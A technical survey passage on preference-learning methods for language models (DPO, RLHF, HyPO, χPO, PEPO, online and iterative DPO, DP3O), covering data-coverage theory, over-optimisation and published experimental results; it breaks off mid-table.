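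A small example shows how the results can differ when one of the models is too limited. On each of three prompts, a language model can give a detailed answer or a brief one, and the reference policy gives each half the time. The reward for the detailed answer is 5 higher on the first prompt and 1.5 lower on each of the other two, so it is 0.67 higher on average. Suppose the policy must give detailed answers at the same rate on every prompt. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best rate is 99.9%.

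RLHF finds this setting if its reward model can represent the three gaps, but DPO does not. Judges prefer the detailed answer 99.3% of the time on the first prompt and 18.2% of the time on each of the other two, which averages to 45.3%. DPO fits its one setting to that average and gives detailed answers 13% of the time. The logistic curve is so flat at a gap of 5 that the large benefit on the first prompt counts for less than the two small losses together.

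The advantage reverses if the policy can treat each prompt separately but the reward model has only one value for detail. The reward model then fits a gap of $-0.19$ on all three prompts, and PPO moves all three to 13% detailed answers. DPO still learns the right style for each prompt. If both models have the same limitation, both methods end at 13%. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) analyses the two methods under misspecified model classes of this kind. The example suggests that neither method is better in general, and that the relative capacity of the reward model and the policy matters.

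### Coverage

The methods can also differ when both models are flexible enough. Song and colleagues point out that the equivalence holds only if the implicit reward is right for every response, but learning from data makes it accurate only on average, over responses like those in the dataset. They assume the dataset's responses come from the reference policy and analyze how well that policy covers the responses of other policies.

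Global coverage requires a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that, for every policy $\pi$, every prompt and every response,

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}.$$

Since $\pi$ could always give the response that is least likely under the reference policy, $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least the number of possible responses, which is about $10^{470}$ for responses of 100 tokens. Local coverage requires the same inequality only for policies within a KL divergence $\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}$ of the reference policy, so its constant $C_{\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}}$ can be much smaller.

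Song and colleagues use three responses to show that DPO can fail without global coverage. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B half the time each and never gives C. As before, judges prefer A to B 75% of the time and $\beta = 0.1$, so the ideal policy gives A 99.998% of the time. Lowering the implicit rewards of A and B by 0.01 each multiplies both probabilities by $e^{-0.01/0.1} = 0.905$, and the remaining 9.5% goes to C. Because the reference policy never gives C, the KL divergence from it is now infinite and the objective is minus infinity.

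This error doesn't affect the DPO loss, which depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of A and B. That difference hasn't changed, so the loss would allow C any share below 100%. The proof restricts C to 9.5% by assuming that the implicit reward has a root-mean-square error of 0.01 on the reference policy's responses, which preference data can't guarantee. A smaller $\beta$ makes the problem worse, and at $\beta = 0.01$ the same error gives C 63%. IPO fails in the same way because its loss also constrains only the ratio of A to B.

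The infinite KL is an idealisation, since a neural network gives every response nonzero probability. If the reference policy gave C a probability of $10^{-50}$, the KL would be about 11.3 and the penalty 1.13, which is still bad because it slightly exceeds the reward gap between A and B. However, the theorem shows only that such a policy is consistent with accurate learning on the dataset, not that training would find it.

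### Two guarantees and a bounded reward

Song and colleagues also prove upper bounds on the shortfall in the KL-regularised objective $J$. If $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the implicit or explicit reward on the reference policy's responses, then

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) \lesssim C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}, \qquad J(\pi^\star) - J(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}) \lesssim C_{\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

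Both proofs bound the shortfall by the reward error on responses from the best policy and the learned policy. The data limit this error only on the reference policy's responses, and the error on the other two policies' responses can be larger by a factor of up to the coverage constant.

RLHF can use the smaller constant because the KL divergence between its policy and the reference policy is bounded. If the learned reward always lies between $-R'$ and $R'$, this divergence is at most $2R'/\beta$, which is 20 when $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

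The separation depends on that bound on the reward. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would also fail on their counterexample if the reward model could give C an unlimited reward. They consider this unrealistic because practitioners usually clip or normalise rewards during PPO. DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit because it grows with the log-ratio of two probabilities. Excluding every policy whose KL exceeds $2R'/\beta$ gives DPO the same kind of guarantee as RLHF. The theorem therefore requires control over how far the policy moves from the reference policy, but it doesn't show that a separate reward model is necessary.

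The bounds are also far too loose to predict how much better RLHF should be. With the values above, the RLHF policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to $e^{20}$, or 485 million. If the constant is that large, a root error of 0.01 gives a bound of about 5 million, even though the rewards lie between $-1$ and $1$.

### Why the penalty weakens

DPO's loss does contain something like a KL penalty, but it works only near the reference policy. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain why by expanding the loss around the starting point. Let $\rho$ be the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's, where each log-ratio compares the policy with the reference policy. For small $\beta\rho$, the DPO loss on one pair is approximately

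$$\ln 2 - \frac{\beta\rho}{2} + \frac{\beta^2\rho^2}{8}.$$

The middle term rewards the policy for separating winner from loser, and the last term penalises it for separating them too far. If the current policy generated the pairs, the gradient of the average $\rho^2$ would be proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence, as Tang and colleagues showed in earlier work. DPO's pairs come from a fixed source, so this relation stops holding as the policy changes. The last term can then lower the probability of both responses in a pair and raise that of responses outside the data.

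To fix the penalty, Song and colleagues propose Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which adds an explicit KL term to DPO. At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on a batch of labelled pairs. It also samples new responses from the current policy and compares their probabilities under the current and reference policies to estimate the gradient of the KL divergence. It then updates the policy using both terms. The regularisation is therefore on-policy, but the preference labels all come from the original dataset.

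They compared HyPO with DPO on TL;DR, a summarisation dataset, using Pythia language models of two sizes and GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 45 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49 |

HyPO's lower KL is expected, since the method penalises KL directly. The win rates are more informative. On the larger model, HyPO leads by 6 percentage points, well above the variation between the three training runs. On the smaller model, it leads by 4 points, but the standard deviation is about 2.5 for each method, so that result is less certain. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO has achieved on this task, which Song and colleagues take as a sign that coverage may not explain all of RLHF's advantage. One of their hypotheses is that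 a separate reward model generalises better.

They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat data. On AlpacaEval 2, HyPO's win rate was 32.2% and DPO's was 30.9%. On MT-Bench, DPO lowered the model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, whereas HyPO kept it at 8.09. But HyPO also penalized long answers in this experiment, so the results don't isolate the effect of the KL term. Sampling also slowed training, which took 18 hours with HyPO and 3 with DPO.

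Nguyen and colleagues try to get the effect of fresh samples without generating any. They multiply each pair's loss by the importance weight

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

If training has doubled the winner's probability and cut the loser's to a tenth, the pair gets a weight of 0.2. The current policy would rarely produce that pair, so it should have little influence on training.

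The weights vary enormously for long responses. If each of 100 tokens becomes 5% more likely, the probability of the whole response rises by a factor of 131, and a pair of such responses gets a weight of about 17,000. The method therefore caps the weights, which makes training more stable but introduces some bias. Nguyen and colleagues report that the method reduces the decline in quality during training, especially when $\beta$ is small. It can't help with response C, though, because it only reweights responses that are already in the dataset. Their theorem therefore assumes that the current and reference policies can produce exactly the same set of responses.

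### Responses outside the data

Several groups have observed that DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred responses as well as the rejected ones. The policy can still improve when this happens. Song and colleagues describe a case with three responses whose features are $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,1)$. Suppose their rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10, the reference policy gives each a third of the time, and the dataset compares only the first two. (The paper prints the two reward weights the other way round, which would make the first response the best.) A linear model fitted to these comparisons can assign the third response an even higher reward. With $\beta = 1$, the DPO policy then gives the third response 98.9% of the time, and both responses in the dataset become less likely.

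They confirmed this in a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features, in which the dataset compared only 50 of the responses. Both DPO and a reinforcement learning method raised the probability of the best response, which wasn't in the data. In another simulation, each response was independent, so the comparisons contained no information about unseen responses. DPO still raised the unseen responses' average probability. The choice of optimiser or parametrisation probably contributed to this. If the policy started uniform and had a separate softmax score for each response, plain gradient steps would lower that average, because each step raises one seen response's score and lowers another's by the same amount.

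Wrong extrapolation leads to over-optimisation, in which the training objective keeps improving while response quality declines. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, ask whether incomplete data makes this unavoidable or whether existing algorithms use the data badly. They conclude that the algorithms are largely the cause, and that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent over-optimisation even when it works as intended.

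One of their examples has four responses, named here Safe, Gem, Dud, and Filler. The reference policy produces Safe 50% of the time, Gem and Dud 5% each, and Filler 40%. Safe has a reward of 0.5, Gem 1, and the other two 0. The learner considers two reward functions, the true one and another that swaps the rewards of Gem and Dud. A dataset of ten pairs has a 12% chance of containing neither Gem nor Dud. In that case, both reward functions fit the data equally well, and the learner may choose the wrong one.

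| Policy after choosing the wrong reward | Share of Safe | Share of Dud | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, for comparison | 50% | 5% | 0.30 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 6% | 94% | 0.03 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.5$ | 62% | 17% | 0.33 |
| $\chi$PO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 72% | 26% | 0.36 |

No method could learn from this dataset that Gem is the best response. But the dataset contains Safe, and a good method should do nearly as well as a policy that always gives Safe. DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ does much worse than the reference policy. A larger $\beta$ prevents most of this drop in performance in this example, but Huang and colleagues also construct a more elaborate example in which DPO fails for every $\beta$.

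### A stronger penalty

$\chi$PO, the method in the last row of the table, is Huang and colleagues' modification of DPO. It adds a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which is equivalent, up to constants, to the coverage coefficient

$$\mathcal C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

averaged over prompts. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it reacts much less to large ratios. Suppose a policy gives 10% of its probability to a response that the reference policy gives once in a million times. That response adds only 1.15 to the KL divergence but 10,000 to $\mathcal C^\pi$.

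The coefficient is also a better measure of risk. If the reward model has a root-mean-square error of $\epsilon$ on the reference policy's responses, its average error on the responses of $\pi$ is at most about $\epsilon\sqrt{\mathcal C^\pi}$. Penalizing $\mathcal C^\pi$ therefore discourages the policy from favoring responses whose reward estimates are unreliable. This applies the principle behind FREEHAND, pessimism, without searching for the worst plausible reward function.

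Optimising the reward with this penalty doesn't require a separate reward model either. The derivation of DPO goes through with a different link between reward and policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\phi\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right) + Z(x), \qquad \phi(z) = z + \log z.$$

$Z(x)$ is again the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from the loss. The $z$ in $\phi$ comes from the chi-squared penalty and the $\log z$ from the KL penalty. The KL penalty is needed because a chi-squared penalty alone can reduce some probabilities to exactly zero, where the formula fails. In code, $\chi$PO replaces DPO's $\log z$ with $z + \log z$ and clips large differences. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of about 11, up to a constant, compared with about 22,000 for DPO.

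For a suitable $\beta$ and any comparison policy $\pi^\star$, Huang and colleagues guarantee that

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal C^{\pi^\star}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $J$ is now the expected reward without a penalty, $n$ the number of labelled pairs and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies under consideration. $R_{\max}$ limits the rewards and $V_{\max}$ the gaps between implicit rewards. The bound depends on how well the data cover $\pi^\star$, whereas bounds for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy in the class. It also assumes that the class contains the optimal policy for the mixed penalty, and that the dataset's responses come from the reference policy.

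This guarantee is useful mainly for policies that resemble the reference policy. A policy that samples four responses from the reference policy and returns the best one has a coefficient of at most 4, so $\chi$PO should compete with it after a moderate number of labels. But if $\pi^\star$ always gives one response that the reference policy produces with probability $10^{-100}$, the coefficient is $10^{100}$. The best $\beta$ depends on $\mathcal C^{\pi^\star}$, which is unknown in advance. With a fixed rule for choosing $\beta$, the bound grows in proportion to the coefficient instead of its square root.

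Huang and colleagues tested $\chi$PO and DPO on TL;DR with a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. The table shows each method's win rate against a common baseline, as judged by GPT-4o. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| $\beta$ | Epochs | $\chi$PO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

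$\chi$PO and DPO perform about equally at the standard setting in the first row, which is also the best setting for both. $\chi$PO degrades less with long training or a badly chosen $\beta$. The comparison is somewhat tilted towards $\chi$PO, though, because it adds a second penalty to DPO's and so regularises more strongly at the same $\beta$.

The guarantee assumes that preferences come from a hidden reward. Huang and colleagues prove that covering one good policy isn't enough when preferences can be circular. The target is then a von Neumann winner, a policy that no other policy beats, and checking this requires data on the other policies' responses too. An iterative version of $\chi$PO has a guarantee if, for any policy, the data cover some opposing policy that does nearly as well against it as the best opponent would.

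### When the source of the data is unknown

$\chi$PO's guarantee fails when the responses in the dataset don't come from the reference policy, which is common in practice. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, and a developer can't look up the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to its answers.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, estimate uncertainty from disagreement between models instead. Their method, PEPO, works as follows:

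1. Split the labelled pairs into $L$ separate parts.
2. Train a policy on each part with a slightly more cautious version of the DPO loss. The policies share one base network and differ only in small added sets of weights.
3. For each response, take the lowest probability that any of the policies gives it, after a correction for each prompt, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

Suppose one policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30%, and another gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. Ignoring the correction, the minimum values are 60%, 10% and 10%, which rescale to 75%, 12.5% and 12.5%. A rises above its average of 60% because both policies give it the same high probability. B and C fall below their average of 20% because only one policy gives each of them 30%.

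Nobody can calculate the rescaled probabilities for full responses, but PEPO can still sample responses according to them. It draws a response from one of the policies and accepts it with probability equal to the lowest probability any of the policies gives that response, divided by the probability given by the policy it was drawn from. In the example, it accepts 80% of draws. It needs more draws when the policies disagree more.

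The shortfall in the KL-regularised objective is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^\star e^{R_{\max}}\,|X|\,|A|^2}{N}},$$

leaving out logarithms, for $|X|$ prompts, $|A|$ possible responses and $N$ labelled pairs. $C^\star$ measures how well the true source of the data covers the comparison policy, and PEPO needs to know neither $C^\star$ nor the source. The price is a return to tables. The bound treats every response as unrelated to every other, so with $10^{470}$ possible responses it is meaningless for a language model. The theorem also requires a large number of policies. With 100 prompts, 10 responses to each and a 5% chance of failure, $L$ has to be 43.

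Barla and colleagues used far fewer policies in their experiments, and two or three were enough to prevent a decline in quality. They trained on UltraFeedback and measured win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2. DPO's win rate rose for a few epochs and then dropped, and stopping at the lowest validation loss didn't select the best version. At each method's best epoch, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons when the starting model was Llama-3.1-8B and 87.2% when it was Mistral-7B. $\chi$PO won 70.7% and 82.8%. DPO+SFT, which adds a term to DPO that keeps typical responses likely, won 69.7% and 72.4%.

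These results support combining several policies on data from mixed sources, but they don't closely test the theorem, whose guarantee covers only sampling and rejecting whole responses. The large experiments instead combined the policies token by token because that was faster. PEPO also has to run several policies for each answer, and it doesn't yield a single model that a developer could train further. Barla and colleagues leave open whether any method like DPO can have this kind of guarantee for general policy classes when the source of the data is unknown.

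## Direct alignment on samples from the current model

Online DPO replaces the fixed dataset with pairs generated during training. At each step, the current policy generates two responses to each prompt in a batch, a judge picks the better one in each pair, and the policy takes a DPO update before it samples again. In Guo and colleagues' online AI feedback method, the judge is a language model.

In Song and colleagues' three-response example, offline DPO could produce a policy that gives response C 9.5% of the time, although C never appears in the training data. If pairs were instead sampled from that policy, about 18% would contain C, and the loss would lower C's probability when the judge ranked it below the other response. But online training can correct only the responses it samples, so a response with a probability of one in a billion stays out of the data whether it is good or bad.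 Some later methods therefore add deliberate exploration.

Two samples from the same policy can also be too alike to be informative. If judges prefer A to B 75% of the time and $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy gives A 99.998% of the time, so only about one sampled pair in 30,000 would contain both responses.

The reference policy in the loss should stay fixed throughout training. Some versions replace it with the latest policy after each round, which Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) warn against in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. If every round finds its exact optimum, replacing the reference makes the policy after $K$ rounds proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{Kr/\beta}$, as if $\beta$ had been divided by $K$. For example, suppose $\beta = 1$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives responses A and B equal probability, and A's reward is higher by $\ln 3$. The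 odds of A over B stay at 3 to 1 with a fixed reference, but with a moving one they reach 9 to 1 after two rounds and 59,049 to 1 after ten.

### Large batches and a second sampling policy

An AI judge can answer after every update, but human labellers need larger batches. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) analyses a loop that collects preferences in a few large rounds, usually called iterative DPO when the model is trained with DPO. Anthropic and Meta were already doing something similar with PPO, collecting new comparisons about once a week using freshly trained models. For Llama 2, Meta combined 1.5 million existing comparisons with about 1.4 million new ones.

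Xiong and colleagues treat each response as one action, assume a Bradley-Terry judge and a reward that is linear in $d$ features, and measure success by the KL-regularised objective $J$. Most earlier online theory used reward alone, for which the best policy can be deterministic. In each round the learner fits a reward $\hat r$ to all labels so far and computes the policy $\hat\pi$ that is optimal for $\hat r$. The shortfall of $\hat\pi$ is then exactly

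$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}[r - \hat r] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r - r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\|\hat\pi).$$

The first term measures how much the fitted reward undervalues the best policy's responses, and the second how much it overvalues the learner's own. Labels on the learner's own samples help reduce the second term. The first is harder to reduce because the learner can't sample from $\pi^\star$, so it may never generate the responses that the reward undervalues.

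For this reason, the two responses in a pair come from different policies. One policy is always $\hat\pi$. If the starting dataset is diverse enough, the other can be the reference policy. Otherwise it is an enhancer, the policy whose comparison with $\hat\pi$ is most uncertain, as in Ye and colleagues' later algorithm. The enhancer can differ from $\hat\pi$ only as long as $\beta$ times the KL divergence between them is no larger than the uncertainty.

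With an enhancer, the guarantee requires no starting data and about $d$ rounds of $\kappa^2 d/\varepsilon^2$ labels each, ignoring constants and logarithms. For 10 features, $\kappa = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 10 rounds of 25,000 labels. The total, $\kappa^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$, is of the same order as REGIME's.

Practitioners make the two responses differ in simpler ways. Anthropic paired versions of a model from different points in training, and Meta also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are. Xiong and colleagues suggest using the best of $n$ responses from $\hat\pi$ as the second response.

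The main experiment gave every preference method the same number of labels. It trained a 3-billion-parameter model on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, with a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. Offline DPO used 77,000 labelled pairs. Iterative DPO started with 25,000 and collected another 52,000 over three rounds, each time comparing the current policy with the starting model.

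| Method | Source of responses | Labels from the judge | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Fixed dataset | 77,000, all at the start | 2.15 |
| RSO | New samples from the starting model | 77,000, all at the start | 2.25 |
| Multi-step RSO | New samples in several stages | 77,000, all at the start | 2.59 |
| Iterative DPO | Fixed dataset, then new samples in three rounds | 25,000 at the start, 52,000 later | 2.67 |

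RSO, or rejection sampling optimisation, fits a reward model to the original labels and uses it to select and label new responses for DPO. It keeps each response with a probability that depends on its estimated reward, so that the kept responses are distributed like samples from the ideal policy for that reward model. If the best response scores 1 higher than a typical one and $\beta = 0.1$, RSO keeps about one in 22,000 responses. Multi-step RSO lowers $\beta$ gradually and samples from a better policy at each stage. In this example, 11 stages would each keep about 40% of responses.

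Multi-step RSO achieved 85% of iterative DPO's gain over offline DPO without any new labels from the judge. The remaining difference is uncertain. When GPT-4 compared each method with offline DPO on 100 prompts like those in training, iterative DPO scored 65% and multi-step RSO 57%, but on prompts from another dataset, iterative DPO scored 59% and multi-step RSO 60%. Response length doesn't explain the gain over DPO well, because RSO produced the longest responses on average but scored much lower than iterative DPO.

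Length was more of a problem in a larger test, which started from a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model and used the best of eight samples. After three rounds, the model had a win rate of 30.5% on AlpacaEval 2, but only 24.2% when corrected for length. Xiong and colleagues think their judge favoured long answers.

### Comparing methods at equal KL

Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training, using an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model in place of people to relabel an existing dataset. The offline method trains a 770-million-parameter policy on this dataset with the IPO loss. The online method first trains a 770-million-parameter preference model on the dataset, then applies the IPO loss to pairs that the current policy generates and this smaller preference model labels.

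Both kinds of training eventually over-optimise, and they may move away from the starting policy at different speeds. Tang and colleagues therefore compared policies at the same KL divergence from the starting policy. They scored each policy by how often the golden model preferred its responses to those of a strong fixed policy.

On all four datasets, online training generally did better than offline training at equal KL and reached a higher peak. The lead was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for harmlessness and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. Lack of tuning is unlikely to explain the gap, because the offline results came from a search over learning rates, regularisation strengths and training lengths, while the online method used one setting.

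The first explanation tested was coverage, meaning that the online method sees more varied responses. Training an offline policy on all the pairs from an online run, in random order, helped little, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where it closed most of the gap. Offline training on the same pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly, so the order must matter. A little shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the large batches in iterative DPO are acceptable as long as they don't get too old.

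Tang and colleagues tested whether offline training did worse because its data were poor. They generated pairs from the finished online policy, which had a high win rate, and had the golden model label them. A policy trained offline on these pairs improved only slightly on the starting policy. Training worked much better on pairs that combined a response from the starting policy with one from an online policy after 800 steps. The offline learner benefited more from responses close to its own than from better responses it would rarely generate.

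They also used each policy's implicit reward to predict the preferred response in each pair. Offline policies classified 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly. Online policies were right slightly less than half the time but generated better responses. Among the offline policies, classification accuracy also had little relation to win rate.

A policy can classify a pair of responses correctly while rarely generating either one. Suppose the starting policy gives the winner and the loser 1% of the time each, and training lowers these shares to 0.1% and 0.001%. The policy now classifies the pair correctly by a wide margin, but the pair gives no information about the other 99.9% or so of its responses. An online policy, by contrast, learns to compare responses that it currently gives, but nothing keeps it accurate on the old dataset.

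Two further tests limit the conclusion about coverage. Tang and colleagues first replaced IPO with a loss that only imitates the winner of each pair. Online training still beat ordinary offline training on most datasets, but training on the shuffled online pairs did about as well as online training. They also tried policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters. As model size increased, the gap between ordinary offline and online training narrowed slowly, while the gap between shuffled and online data narrowed faster on two of three tasks. Coverage may therefore explain more of the difference in larger models than in the main experiment.

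### When a model's own samples help

Two other 2024 papers studied the same question. Tajwar and colleagues' *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* varied whether training used on-policy samples and whether it used a contrastive loss, which pushes the loser's probability down as well as the winner's up. According to Tang and colleagues' summary, the paper found no clear advantage for online training when the highest-reward responses already lie within the offline data. Shusheng Xu and colleagues' *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* compared complete methods and focused on improving PPO's implementation. PPO differs from DPO in its loss and its use of a reward model as well as in its sampling, so that comparison can't isolate the effect of on-policy data.

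*Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) changed only the source of the responses and kept the loss and the judge the same. Each model was trained with DPO for two rounds, and in each round the pairs came either from the UltraFeedback dataset or from the model itself. The preference model PairRM labelled both kinds. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

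| Training data | Llama-3-8B | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Dataset | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own samples | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Dataset, then dataset | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Dataset, then own samples | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own samples, then dataset | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own samples, then own samples | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

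Llama-3 always gained more from its own samples than from the dataset, while Phi-2 always gained more from the dataset. Zephyr did best when it trained on the dataset first and then on its own samples. Sun and colleagues conclude that alignment has two stages. A weak model first needs diverse responses to learn which responses the judge prefers, and its own samples become more useful once it can produce good ones.

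They tested this on Zephyr with a third set of pairs, generated by Llama-3, whose responses were better than UltraFeedback's but less diverse. In the first round, training on the Llama-3 pairs raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 percentage points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. After a first round on UltraFeedback, the Llama-3 pairs raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback and 12.5 for Zephyr's own samples. Good responses from another model therefore provided much of the second-round benefit. Tang and colleagues found little benefit from high-quality pairs, but they tried them only on a policy at the start of training, when Zephyr didn't gain much from Llama-3's responses either.

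To decide when to switch, Sun and colleagues have the judge compare the model's samples with the dataset's responses. If the model's samples win more than half of the comparisons, they recommend training on those samples. At the start, Llama-3 won 62% of comparisons, Zephyr 40% and Phi-2 23%. Following this rule selected the better data in eight of the nine cases in the table. The exception was Zephyr after a first round on its own samples, when it won 58% of comparisons but training on the dataset helped more.

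The rule also helps explain the results at equal KL. Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned the starting policy on both responses in each pair, so its samples were probably about as good as the dataset's from the start. Phi-2 was much weaker than the models that generated UltraFeedback's responses. However, even a model that passes the test can get worse after switching to its own samples. Llama-3 passed, but when Sun and colleagues replaced DPO with another loss, SLiC-HF, its win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7% after the switch.

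### The role of the preference model

In Tang and colleagues' main comparison, the online method has both fresh samples and a separate preference model. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, argue that the preference model accounts for much of the online method's advantage. Xiong and colleagues, and Song and colleagues, had already suggested that a separate reward model might generalise better than a policy.

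Zhang and colleagues trained Pythia language models on Anthropic's dialogue data, with a larger reward model providing the true preferences. The explicit preference model started from the same checkpoint as the policy but had an output layer that gave each response a single score. It matched the true preference probabilities more closely than DPO's implicit reward and was better at picking the best and worst of several new responses. The implicit reward could also memorise randomly flipped labels, which the explicit model couldn't. An implicit reward sums a log-ratio for every token, which gives it far more freedom to fit noise.

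DP3O aims to use this advantage without generating new responses. It first trains an explicit preference model on the fixed dataset, then trains the policy on a weighted average of the original labels and the preference model's probabilities. If the preference model gives the labelled winner a 75% chance and the original label has a weight of 0.2, the target is $0.8\times0.75+0.2 = 80\%$. Unlike a hard label, this gives the policy's odds a finite target, but with $\beta = 0.1$ that target is still about a million times the reference odds.

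The comparison with iterative DPO used the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. In each of three rounds, iterative DPO took a third of the prompts and generated eight responses per prompt, and the explicit model chose the best and worst of the eight for training. The table shows win rates averaged over two sets of opposing responses. For the last two columns, Zhang and colleagues flipped some of the labels in the original dataset.

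| Method | Original labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.2% | 40.9% | 19.3% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.8% | 44.2% | 12.8% |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With the original labels, DP3O closes half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO, and it takes 1.55 hours to train instead of 2.67. The introduction calls the explicit model "the key factor" in the gap, but half is a better match for the later, more cautious statement that it explains part of it. None of these runs keeps the fresh samples and removes the explicit model, which would show how much the samples contribute by themselves. The round-by-round results suggest that they contribute something. All three rounds use the same preference model, yet iterative DPO overtakes offline DPO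 only in the third. (Later rounds also add more prompts and more training, so this isn't a clean test.)

Zhang and colleagues write that earlier studies overlooked the quality of the reward model. Tang and colleagues did examine it, and found that a separate preference model was more accurate than a policy of the same size. Their shuffled dataset comes closest to testing the strong claim, because the explicit model had labelled every pair in it. If those labels were the main source of the advantage, offline training on the shuffled pairs should have nearly matched online training, but with IPO it did so only on the Chatbot Arena data.

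The other studies support this. Even when PairRM labelled both kinds of data, two rounds of training on Llama-3's own samples gave a win rate 17 points higher than two rounds on the dataset. Kim and colleagues report that methods that train a policy to match a reward model's scores also worked better with samples from the current policy. An explicit reward model and fresh samples therefore seem to be separate advantages, and the two papers conflict only if one takes "the key factor" literally.

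The last column of the table shows a risk of combining them. With 45% of the labels flipped, the explicit model becomes unreliable, and iterative DPO gets worse in every round because each round trains the policy on more of that model's mistakes. DP3O degrades less because its soft labels preserve some of the model's uncertainty and it trains only on the original dataset.

### How coverage improves during training

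Song and colleagues' theory treats coverage as a fixed property of the data. Kim and colleagues study how coverage changes when each batch comes from a better policy than the last. Their argument doesn't require an exploration bonus.

They consider policies of the form

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)},$$

where $\phi$ is a list of $d$ known features and $\theta^\star$ gives the ideal policy $\pi^\star$. They measure coverage by how much the features vary between a policy's responses. If $V(\pi)$ is the covariance matrix of the features under $\pi$, the coverage constant of $\pi$ is the smallest $C$ for which $V(\pi^\star) \le C\,V(\pi)$ in every direction.

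Suppose the only feature is whether an answer cites a source. The ideal policy cites one in half of its answers, and the starting policy in one of every thousand. The feature's variance is 0.25 under the ideal policy and about 0.001 under the starting policy, so $C$ is about 250. Of 10,000 pairs sampled from the starting policy, only about 20 contain one answer with a source and one without, and only those pairs provide information about whether the judge likes sources. If training on those 20 labels raises the share of answers with sources to 5%, the next 10,000 pairs include 950 informative ones, and $C$ falls to about 5.

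The theorem turns this into a recursion. Let $r_k$ be the distance between the learner's parameters and $\theta^\star$ after $k$ rounds, and let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage constant of any policy within distance $r$ of $\theta^\star$. A round with $n$ labels gives

$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx a\,\frac{C(r_k)}{n},$$

where $a$ collects the other factors. In general $C(r)$ is at most $e^{2r}$. The table uses that upper limit, a starting distance of 3, and a batch just large enough for the first round to reduce the distance to 1.

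| Round | Distance before | Coverage constant | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
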